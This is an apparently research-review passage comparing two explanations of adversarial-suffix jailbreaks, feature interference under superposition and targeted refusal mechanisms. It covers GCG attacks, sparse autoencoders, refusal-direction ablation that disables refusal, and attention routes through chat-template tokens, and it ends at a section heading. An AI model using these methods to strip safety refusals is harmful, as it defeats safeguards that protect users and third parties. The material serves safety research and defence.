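# Experiments to tell feature interference from targeted mechanisms in language model jailbreaks

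## Jailbreaks, feature directions and sparse autoencoders

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Many jailbreaks use ordinary language. Others follow a harmful request with a string of apparent gibberish that a search program found by trial and error. It is not obvious why gibberish should affect refusal, and researchers have two main explanations. The first, interference, is that a model stores so many concepts in a limited space that they overlap, and the string activates many unrelated concepts whose small overlaps add up to suppress refusal. The second, a targeted mechanism, is that the string acts on a few identifiable parts of the model that control refusal.

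Both accounts have some evidence. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that crowding may be the main reason tiny changes to an input can fool a neural network. Their experiments used toy networks and an image classifier, so applying the argument to refusal in language models needs separate evidence. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied jailbreaks directly and traced their effect to one narrow route through the model. Which account is right matters for defence, because developers could guard a handful of components more easily than they could remove crowding, which is a by-product of how a model stores everything it has learned.

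### Refusal training and adversarial suffixes

Developers first train a language model on a large amount of internet text, some of it objectionable. They then fine-tune the model to decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's existing weights, and successful jailbreaks show that the ability to answer harmful requests can remain afterward.

People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand. A typical one sets up a story, such as one about a grandmother who used to recite the forbidden instructions at bedtime. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks into wrappers, which put the original request inside a larger text, and re-writers, which paraphrase it. A reader can usually guess why either kind might work, because the text hides the request or changes its apparent purpose.

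An adversarial suffix is a string, found by automated search, that an attacker appends to a request to jailbreak the model. It usually means nothing to a human reader, so researchers have to look inside the model to explain why it works. Because the suffix leaves the wording of the request unchanged, they can compare the model's internal state with and without it and know that the request's wording did not cause the difference.

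Most of the relevant studies use Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG automatically searches for a suffix to add to a request. It uses gradients, which estimate how changing the input tokens would affect the model's output, to choose which changes to the suffix to try. Some of the suffixes it finds work on many requests, and even on models not used in the search.

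The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that yield a harmful answer according to a stated grader. Graders differ, and some are crude, so a success rate means little unless the grader is named. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so even a page of nonsense could count as a success. Ben-Tov and colleagues used a trained classifier that scores the harmfulness of an answer from 0 to 1, and counted only scores of 0.65 or more. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, used two classifiers and a refusal heuristic.

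### The route from suffix to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector of numbers for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes the current vector as input and adds its result back:

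new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, so only attention carries information from one position to another. Attention consists of many heads working in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the positions up to and including the current one, takes some information from their residual streams, and adds a transformed version of it to the stream at the current position. A head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Because the heads' outputs are added together, a researcher can remove or replace one head's contribution and leave the rest in place.

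The chat software inserts a few fixed chat-template tokens before the model's answer to mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn. The tokens themselves carry no information about the request, but the model computes the first token of its answer from the residual stream at the last of them. Any information about the request that affects that first token must therefore reach that position.

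Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a suffix cannot alter the model's representation of the request before it. It can change the first word of the answer only by influencing, through attention, the chat-template tokens that follow it, some of which may pass that influence on to others. Once the answer has begun, each new token can also attend to the suffix directly. An experimenter can block each of these routes separately.

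### Features, directions and superposition

A feature, here, is a property of the input that a model represents as a direction in its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The residual stream is one set of these activations. In word embeddings, for example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. If features work this way, an activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, and a later layer can read off one feature by measuring how far the vector points along its direction. Researchers have also reported that removing one direction, called the refusal direction, makes a model stop refusing.

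This picture is a hypothesis about networks, and the word "feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions. They lean towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but admit that this is slightly circular.

An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a model represents more features than the space has dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be orthogonal.

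Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced superposition in very small networks. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their overlap (the cosine of the angle) is about 0.31. If one feature is active at strength 1, the readout for its neighbour is 0.31 even when the neighbour is absent. If the features on both sides are active at strength 1, the readout rises to 0.62. This change in one feature's readout, caused by other active features whose directions overlap with it, is called interference. A network can suppress small false readings with a threshold,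 and most false readings are small when features are rarely active together. According to the interference account, an attacker can deliberately cause the rare combinations that produce large ones.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how far any of this carries over to large models. Experimenters can measure every overlap exactly in a toy network because they choose its features, but nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model.

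### Sparse autoencoders

The nearest substitute for that list comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a model's activations. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Call the activation h. The encoder turns it into a longer vector z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation h':

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

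h' = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction in the model's activation space. The dictionary has many more latents than the activation has entries, typically 16 times as many in the SAEs that Saiyed and colleagues used. Training reduces the difference between h and h' and, in the basic design, penalises large values in z, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token.

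Many papers, including that of Assogba and colleagues, call latents "features", but a latent is at best an approximation of a feature. Training optimizes only for accurate and sparse reconstruction, and a dictionary can achieve both without matching anything the model uses. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one latent each without revealing any structure.

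The reconstruction error, e = h − h', is the part of the activation that the SAE's output leaves out. It can hold information the model needs. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's activation with its reconstruction while the model ran. With an SAE of 16 million latents in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older metric, which compares the damage with that of setting the activation to zero. That score is high mostly because zeroing the activation does so much damage. Saiyed and colleagues also pass only h' to the later layers, whereas Assogba and colleagues change selected latents and then add e back to preserve the rest of the activation.

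L0 is the number of latents active on a given token or input. In a ReLU SAE, every latent with a positive value before the ReLU is active. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which gives each latent its own threshold and sets anything below it to zero. L0 varies with the input in both designs. A TopK SAE, the type Gao and colleagues adopted, keeps the k largest latents and zeroes the rest, so k fixes L0 in advance.

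To illustrate the difference, suppose five latents have values of 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.8 before the cut-off on one token, and 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.8 and 0.9 on another.

| SAE type | Rule | L0, first token | L0, second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | keep values above 0 | 4 | 5 |
| JumpReLU | keep values above a threshold, here 0.5 for all | 2 | 5 |
| TopK | keep the k largest, here k = 3 | 3 | 3 |

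The second token activates more of the dictionary, but the TopK count does not show it. Latents outside the top k are left out of the reconstruction, and what they would have contributed can end up in the error. The L0 of a TopK SAE therefore cannot show whether a suffix activates unusually many latents.

The name BatchTopK can mislead, because L0, the number of active latents per token, is fixed only on average. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) apply the limit to a whole batch of activations during training and use a single threshold afterwards. L0 ranged from one latent on some tokens to more than 80 on others.

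L0 is also used to label SAEs. Saiyed and colleagues compare SAEs for one layer of the model Gemma-2 9B with L0 values from 11 to 310. These values describe how sparse each SAE is in general, not how many latents a particular jailbreak activates. When L0 is measured over a whole prompt, the report should also state whether it is an average per token or a count of all the latents that fire anywhere in the prompt, since a longer prompt inflates the count.

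### Correlation and intervention

A latent that fires strongly whenever a suffix succeeds might help cause the jailbreak. It could equally be responding to strange punctuation that successful suffixes happen to contain, and have no influence on the answer. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) points out that observation shows what information is present in a network, but not necessarily what the network uses. To find out what it uses, an experimenter has to change something inside the model and see whether its output changes.

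Knockout blocks attention from one group of tokens to another to see what depends on that attention. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) used it to find where a model picks up the facts it needs to complete a sentence, and Ben-Tov and colleagues applied it to suffixes. Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to test what they cause. Some authors call patching an interchange intervention, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes to treat the two terms as synonyms.

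The direction of a patch determines whether it tests sufficiency or necessity. If activations from a successful jailbreak turn a failed attempt into a success, they were sufficient for the effect in that setting. If activations from a failed attempt stop a successful one, the activations they replaced were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that neither result implies the other. When two components can each produce the effect alone, disabling either one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe backup heads, which partly compensate when an experimenter disables the heads that normally perform a task. A weak effect from removing one head is therefore poor evidence that the head played no part. A strong effect from patching a whole layer also does not show that a few components within it were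 responsible.

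## The case that jailbreaks work through feature interference

The interference account began with images. A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph, and researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. The changes look like random noise, and an example built to fool one network often fools another. Gorton and Lewis attribute the noisy look to superposition. An attacker can disturb one feature by slightly changing all the features that overlap with it, and since those features have little else in common, the combined change has no visible pattern. Elhage and colleagues, whose 2022 work on toy networks is the starting point for this research, suggest why the examples transfer between networks. If the training data largely determines how features are arranged, networks trained on similar data will have similar overlaps and similar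 weak points.

Adversarial suffixes also look like noise, and some transfer between models. This similarity makes the interference account attractive, but it is only an analogy.

### How small overlaps add up

Let h be the activation vector, v_j the direction of feature j (with length 1) and a_j the strength at which feature j is active. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the readout of feature j as

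v_j·h = a_j + sum over i≠j of a_i(v_j·v_i)

The first term is the feature's own activity, and the sum is the interference.

On ordinary inputs the sum stays small, mainly because features are sparse, so most of the a_i are zero. The nonzero terms also partly cancel when their signs differ. Suppose 40 unrelated features are active at 0.5 and each has an overlap of 0.05 with feature j, positive or negative at random. Each shifts the readout by 0.025, but the total shift is typically only about 0.16. A threshold can then remove what is left. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case in which two features are stored on a single dimension. When the features are rare enough, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder misses at least half of the variation in each.

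An attacker can choose the signs of the overlaps by choosing which features to activate. If all 40 overlaps are negative, the total is −1.0, about six times the typical random sum. Gorton and Lewis relate this to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Its guarantees hold with high probability for random inputs but do not cover inputs designed to break them. Gorton and Lewis add that the damage can grow with depth, because false readings in one layer become inputs to the next, where the attacker can exploit overlaps again.

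To compare the two accounts, suppose a harmful request produces a refusal readout of 1.0 and a suffix reduces it to zero. The suffix could do this through many small overlaps or one large one.

| | Many small overlaps | One large overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Features the suffix activates | 40 | 1 |
| Activity of each | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Overlap of each with refusal | −0.05 | −0.8 |
| Change in refusal readout | −1.0 | −1.0 |
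| Readout regained by removing one feature | 0.025 | 1.0 |
| Length of the total shift | 3.16 | 1.25 |
| Share of the squared shift along the refusal direction | 10% | 64% |

The last two rows assume that the 40 features are orthogonal. A researcher who measured only the refusal readout could not distinguish the two cases, but should be able to by counting active features, removing them one at a time, or looking at the whole shift.

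Thresholds protect a network less well against a jailbreak suffix than in the usual image case, because they remove weak false readings and the suffix has to weaken a true one. If a refusal readout below 0.3 has no effect on later layers, the attacker needs only about 28 of the 40 features.

The overlap of 0.05 is fairly generous to the attacker, because two random directions in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model, typically overlap by about 0.016. With overlaps that small, the attacker would need 128 features at the same activity. Large negative overlaps can also arise in training. Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks tend to place features in opposite directions when the features never occur together. A feature that is active only when a model is complying might therefore point away from refusal, but it would be related to refusal, so a suffix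 that activated it would fit the targeted account. The interference account requires a large number of features that are unrelated to refusal.

### Superposition and vulnerability in toy networks

The toy networks compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then approximately reconstruct the list. Without superposition, the reconstruction of the first feature depends on that feature alone, with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, ...). With superposition, the weights look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, ...), where ε is a small number. Each ε lets an attacker change the reconstruction of the first feature by altering a different feature.

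Elhage and colleagues tested this by attacking the networks with input changes of up to a tenth of the average input's length. Gradient search worked badly on very sparse inputs, because the ReLUs output zero about 99% of the time and then have no gradient. So they calculated the best attack on each feature from the network's weights and used the most damaging one. As they made the features rarer and superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled and closely tracked the number of features stored per dimension.

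Making features rarer also changes the inputs, so the experiment did not vary superposition alone. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge this problem in their own version, but argue that it works against their result, because sparser inputs activate fewer ReLUs, which should make a network harder to attack. They trained 30 networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature present in between a tenth and all of the inputs. They attacked the networks by adding a little random noise and then taking one gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. The dip is at least compatible with the interference account, since a feature in such a pair overlaps only with its partner, and the attacker can't combine many small overlaps.

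Gorton and Lewis then reversed the experiment by making the networks robust and measuring superposition. They used adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked inputs as well as clean ones, here in equal proportions. The resulting networks stored fewer features per dimension at the same sparsity. In the pair they compared in detail, the average interference between features was about half as large in the robust network. Elhage and colleagues had already seen adversarial training reduce superposition, but to eliminate it they needed attacks as large as 80% of the input's length. Gorton and Lewis also found that many of their robust networks were more robust than their level of superposition predicted. They suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps between features matters as well as the amount of superposition.

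This second result has another possible explanation. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated the experiment at four sparsity levels and found that adversarially trained networks drop features altogether. He then built a dataset with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones at every level. Elimadi combines superposition with an older theory that networks are easy to fool because they rely on useful but fragile features. On this reading, adversarial training removes the fragile features, so the network has fewer to store and they are less crowded.

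The dataset made that outcome very likely. Elimadi multiplied the strong features by 6 and the weak ones by 0.2, and set the attack size to a tenth of the average input's length. When each feature is present in a fifth of the inputs, the attack size is roughly 1.3, more than six times the largest value a weak feature can take. The experiment shows that robustness training can reduce superposition by discarding features that an attacker could easily overwhelm, but not that overlap made them easy to overwhelm. Lower superposition in a robust network is therefore weaker evidence for interference than it first appears.

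### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues set out to predict the exact form of the attack. Their toy classifier receives one group of numbers for each of k classes and has to identify the class whose group has the largest sum. It compresses the input into m dimensions, so the classes are in superposition whenever m is smaller than k. Because the right answer follows a simple rule, the experimenters can recompute the true class after an attack. They count an attack as successful only if the network's answer changes and the true class does not.

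The best attack follows from a short calculation. The network computes h = W_e x from the input x, and its score for class c is w_c·h, where w_c is the direction along which it reads that class. Suppose the attacker wants class t to overtake the true class s. The lead of t over s is (w_t − w_s)·h. Adding a change δ to the input adds W_e δ to h, and so changes the lead by

(w_t − w_s)·(W_e δ) = δ·g, where g = W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

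The vector g does not depend on δ, so if δ has length at most ε, δ·g is largest when δ points in the same direction as g. The best attack is therefore δ = εg/‖g‖ (the paper's Proposition 1). For a single input i, which the network writes into h along the direction v_i, the best change is proportional to v_i·(w_t − w_s). The best attack therefore changes inputs that belong to neither class if their directions overlap with w_t − w_s.

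Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with three classes in two dimensions. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1), so an attack from class 1 to class 2 follows the direction (−1, 1). If class 3 lies along (1, 1)/√2, its overlap with (−1, 1) is zero and the best attack does not change its inputs. If class 3 lies along (1, −1)/√2, the overlap is −1.41, so the best attack suppresses the inputs of class 3 more strongly than those of class 1, whose overlap is −1.

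The test of this prediction used projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps that increase the network's error while keeping the total change to the input within a limit. The attacks it found had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the predicted attack for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions scored about zero. Adding a ReLU to the output barely changed the figures for the two larger networks. Attacks that do not use the network's gradients matched the prediction less closely, and one scored 0.55 in the largest network.

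The high cosines are weaker evidence of interference than they seem, because the derivation doesn't assume superposition. In a linear network, the gradient of the lead is g itself, so a gradient-based attack should find it. An independent group repeated the experiments in 2026 and found a near-perfect match even when m equaled k. In that case, the class directions can be orthogonal, and the attacks failed.

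Removing the compression gives stronger evidence. With m equal to k, the network gave every class its own orthogonal direction, and Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts at any of the sizes they tried. An attacker could still change the network's answer, but only by changing the input so that a different class was the correct answer. In another test, when they forced one class direction to stay orthogonal to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs, as the formula requires.

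A narrow bottleneck might also make a network fragile by reducing its capacity. To control for this, Stevinson and colleagues varied the number of classes per dimension (k/m) at two fixed widths and measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs the network still classifies correctly under attack. The independent group repeated this experiment too.

| Classes per dimension | Stevinson and colleagues, 2 dimensions | Stevinson and colleagues, 5 dimensions | Replication, 2 dimensions | Replication, 5 dimensions |
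|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 92.0% | 100% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 87.2% | 79.5% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 59.0% | 50.4% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 33.5% | 18.7% | 30.1% |

Robust accuracy falls from top to bottom in every column, so more crowding at the same width goes with more vulnerability. More crowding also means more classes to confuse, but this cannot fully explain the drop, because robust accuracy is far higher with ten classes in five dimensions than with eight classes in two (87.2% against 11.1% in the original, 70.5% against 18.7% in the replication).

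The effect of capacity is less settled. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that a wider network is more robust at the same level of crowding, although the first row of their results shows the opposite. In the replication, the wider network did worse at two classes per dimension, about the same at three and better at four. The replicators attribute some of the differences to longer training and to a stronger attack, which the paper describes but the released code lacks. The first row is also hard to reconcile with zero successful attacks in 1,000. Robust accuracy counts inputs that the network misclassified before any attack as errors, which may explain part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because the networks were more than 95% accurate before any attack and the first row reports 92.0%.

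Random changes are a weak baseline because most of them do nothing, so the replicators also looked at only those that fooled the network. The average cosine with the predicted attack then rose from about zero to 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21 in the three sizes of network. Projected gradient descent still matched the prediction much better. But because any successful attack has to resemble the prediction to some extent, a comparable test on suffixes should use other successful inputs as its baseline.

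### Image classifiers

The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a bottleneck before the last layer of a vision transformer and trained it to sort small photographs into ten classes. The form of the attacks followed the overlaps between class directions most closely when the bottleneck was narrow. But widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten, one for each class, raised accuracy under attack only from 11.5% to 13.8%, whereas the same step in the toy classifier stopped every attack.

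Stevinson and colleagues use this result to argue that reduced capacity is not the cause of the vulnerability, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% over the same range. But the result also counts against their own account, because relieving the crowding at the last layer hardly reduced the vulnerability, so most of it must have come from somewhere else. Superposition in earlier layers is one possible source, but they did not test it.

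Gorton and Lewis looked at ResNet18, a standard image classifier, in versions that other researchers had adversarially trained against attacks of increasing size. They trained SAEs on each version. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately an SAE reconstructed its activations with the same number of active latents. They take this as a sign of less superposition, because a less crowded network gives an SAE fewer features to disentangle. (They also found that attacked images activate more latents than clean ones.)

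They write that they can think of no other change that would make the SAEs more accurate, but confining the activations to fewer effective dimensions might also do so. Stevinson and colleagues found that stronger weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, had this effect in vision transformers and also made the signs of interference stronger. Such activations should be easier to reconstruct even though their features are more crowded. If robust training also reduces the effective dimension, a lower SAE error could reflect either more or less superposition.

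Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability in the settings they studied, but not that it is necessary. They note that an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change, and in a network with spare capacity that may be something other than superposition. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes in practice, because good explanations exist without it. Gorton and Lewis point out that settling how much it contributes would require varying superposition directly in a real model, which nobody has a way to do.

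### From pixels to suffixes

Four things have to change before the account can apply to jailbreaks.

The most basic difference between image attacks and jailbreak suffixes is the size of the change allowed. An image attack must leave the picture looking the same, and superposition helps explain how so small a change can matter. A suffix has no such limit. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines the attacker's task without restricting how far the suffix moves the activations. This leaves much less for superposition to explain, because a whole string of new tokens could simply activate one feature that strongly opposes refusal. In the numerical example, using that single feature requires a shift of length 1.25, while using the 40 features requires 3.16. For a shift of the same length, an attacker would need more than 256 features with overlaps of −0.05 to do better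 than one with −0.8. The interference account is therefore most plausible if strongly opposed features do not exist or if no suffix can easily activate them.

Tokens are also discrete. An attacker can adjust a pixel by any small amount but has to choose whole tokens, and each token activates several features that depend on the surrounding tokens. Some of those features will increase refusal. The attacker cannot build the ideal δ from Proposition 1 and has to search for a string whose features combine to reduce refusal. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a ten-token suffix can take about 10^51 forms, but even the best of them may be far from the ideal direction, so a poor match with the formula would not refute the interference account.

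The readout formula describes one activation vector, but a suffix acts through the chat-template tokens at later positions, the route that Ben-Tov and colleagues traced. Attention must therefore either carry the interfering features to those tokens or create the interference on the way, and both are possible. Stevinson and colleagues cite evidence that features are in superposition inside attention heads too. A head also computes its attention weights from dot products between vectors, so stray overlaps could redirect its attention. Tracing a jailbreak to a few heads would count against the simplest form of the interference account, but would not rule out interference inside those heads.

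Finally, refusal is harder to study than the classes in the toy classifier, where researchers can read every class direction from the weights, the largest score decides the answer, and a simple sum gives the true class. Refusal unfolds over many tokens. Researchers have to estimate its direction from examples, and that direction may mix several features. They also need a grader to decide whether an attack worked. If several directions contribute to refusal, cancelling one may not be enough to stop it.

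A jailbreak must also leave the model able to understand the request and write a coherent answer. The 40 stray features can leave both abilities intact. The attacker selected them for their negative overlaps with refusal, but their overlaps with any other feature should have mixed signs and largely cancel, so they would shift its readout by only about 0.16.

Activating many features could weaken refusal even without overlap between features. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer processes it, so adding activity in other directions makes the refusal component a smaller part of the whole. Stevinson and colleagues say their theory does not yet cover this kind of rescaling. Finding many active features alongside weaker refusal would therefore not be enough to show that overlap was responsible.

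### Interference in language models

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested part of the idea in language models, although not on refusal. They worked mainly with two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, and looked for pairs of SAE latents whose directions overlap but whose meanings appear unrelated. To compare meanings, they had a language model describe each latent and measured how similar the descriptions were. In one pair, one latent was for locations and the other was for data types in programming languages. They then pushed the model along one latent's direction and measured whether its next-token predictions moved towards words associated with the other.

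They did, and the effect was stronger for pairs with larger overlaps. This relationship held after Gong and colleagues controlled for similarity of meaning. This is direct evidence that activating one feature in a language model can shift its output towards an apparently unrelated one. A second method, which steered with gradients taken from the words that activate a latent most, had effects roughly ten times larger. But the size of the overlap made little difference with this method, so overlap may not have caused the larger effects.

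The effects were small when the intervention was text, which is what a jailbreak uses. Gong and colleagues placed snippets that strongly activate one latent before a prompt and counted how often words of the target type entered the model's 30 most likely next tokens. For locations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, snippets from latents that overlap highly with the target latent succeeded 20.8% of the time, compared with 18.2% for random snippets and 33.8% for snippets from the target latent itself. For science words in Pythia-70M, snippets from highly overlapping latents succeeded less often than random ones, at 23.1% compared with 28.6%.

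The experiment also differs from the jailbreak case because Gong and colleagues tried to raise a target, whereas a suffix has to suppress one. Their clearest effects came from large overlaps, and they did not test whether dozens of overlaps around 0.05 can add up to a change in behaviour.

Some of their pairs may also have been related. Language models that reviewed 459,229 strongly overlapping pairs found a plausible indirect connection in 27.7% of them. In a separate test, a model compared each of 3,800 strongly overlapping pairs with a pair that had equally dissimilar descriptions but much less overlap. It chose the strongly overlapping pair as more related 64.3% of the time. Some of what looks like accidental interference may therefore be a learned association. The same doubt would apply to a suffix, because a feature whose description has nothing to do with refusal may still have a learned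 connection to it.

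## The case that jailbreaks work through targeted mechanisms

The case for targeted mechanisms starts with experiments in which researchers turned refusal off or on by changing a single direction in a language model's activations. If refusal depends on one direction, a jailbreak could work by targeting it.

### The refusal direction

The usual way to find the direction is to run a model on harmful requests and on harmless ones, record the activation h at one layer and token position, and subtract one average from the other:

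r = (mean of h over harmful requests) − (mean of h over harmless requests)

Let r̂ be r scaled to length 1. Removing the direction, or ablation, replaces h with h − (r̂·h)r̂. This sets the component of h along r̂ to zero and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Adding the direction replaces h with h + r. Suppose the harmful average is (3, 1) and the harmless average is (1, 1), so r is (2, 0). Removal turns an activation of (2.5, 4) into (0, 4), and addition turns a harmless activation of (1, 4) into (3, 4).

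In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of removing and adding a direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests at every layer and chat-template token, then kept the direction that best controlled refusal while changing little else. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction at every layer and token largely disabled refusal. Adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests, including one for a list of the benefits of yoga, which a model refused because it said yoga could be dangerous. Removal barely changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so it did not disable refusal by damaging the models in general.

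The direction controlled refusal less completely in the Llama-2 family. When Arditi and colleagues permanently removed it from Llama-2 7B, the model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) but to only 22.6% with it. Llama-2 can apparently still refuse by some means that this direction does not control.

They also tested how an adversarial suffix affects activation along the refusal direction, using one suffix and one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. Across 128 harmful requests, the last token's activation pointed strongly along the refusal direction, and it still did after they appended a random string of the same length. With the adversarial suffix, the similarity fell to about the level of harmless requests. The random-string control shows that extra gibberish alone does not have this effect. The experiment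 linked the drop to a shift in what several attention heads attend to, but it did not otherwise show how the suffix caused it.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could stand for harm or danger. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the difference between the averages mixes harmfulness with refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same method on two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but compares prompts the model refused with prompts it did not. This comes closer to isolating refusal, although the refused prompts are probably more harmful on average.

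### Harmfulness and refusal as separate targets

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, the activations in these cases mostly resembled those of other requests in the same category, harmful or harmless. At the last chat-template token, they resembled those of other requests that got the same response, an answer or a refusal. Leaving out the template tokens also reduced Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 58.9%.

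Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. To harmless requests, they added a question about whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No", so the two directions have different effects. However, a refusal can also naturally begin with "No", so the second result is poor evidence that the model still judged the request harmless.

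Zhao and colleagues report that some jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal without reversing the model's representation of the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) finds that the refusal and harmfulness directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and proposes a similar explanation for certain attacks. A suffix could therefore act on refusal or on the model's assessment of the request, and an experiment that measures only one direction may not distinguish these effects.

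### More than one refusal direction

Refusal may also involve several directions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that control refusal by using gradients instead of averaging activations. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found several directions that work independently, as well as cones of directions that control refusal. A cone here is the set of all combinations of a few perpendicular directions in which no weight is negative. They also found that perpendicular directions need not be independent, because removing one can change how strongly the model expresses another in later layers.

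If several directions control refusal, a suffix could stop a refusal while leaving part of the standard direction in place. But a search optimised to find directions that can control refusal may find some that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs. An optimised direction might even get some of its effect from overlapping with many unrelated features, as suffixes do under the interference account.

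Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 types of refusal, including refusals of hate speech and of questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect in all three models they tested. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and mainly the wording of the refusals differed. In the main results, the directions were added at strengths where most of them made the models refuse nearly everything, so there was little room for differences to appear.

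Removing the directions distinguished them more clearly. In a mixed test, removing a direction computed from general safety refusals stopped only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen 7B, 14.1% in Llama 3 8B and 1.8% in Gemma 2 9B. Removing a single direction computed from all 11 types stopped 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1% respectively. The paper's text describes a much stronger effect for the safety direction, which is hard to reconcile with the first set of figures. One direction can therefore still account for most refusals if researchers compute it from a varied sample.

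Joad and colleagues also looked for SAE latents that fire more often on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. Some of these latents recurred across many types of refusal, and others were specific to a style or subject. Adding the average direction of the top ten made the models refuse, while random sets of latents had much weaker effects. A small group of related latents can therefore produce refusal, but this experiment did not test whether suffixes work by weakening such a group.

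### Do different attacks remove the same feature?

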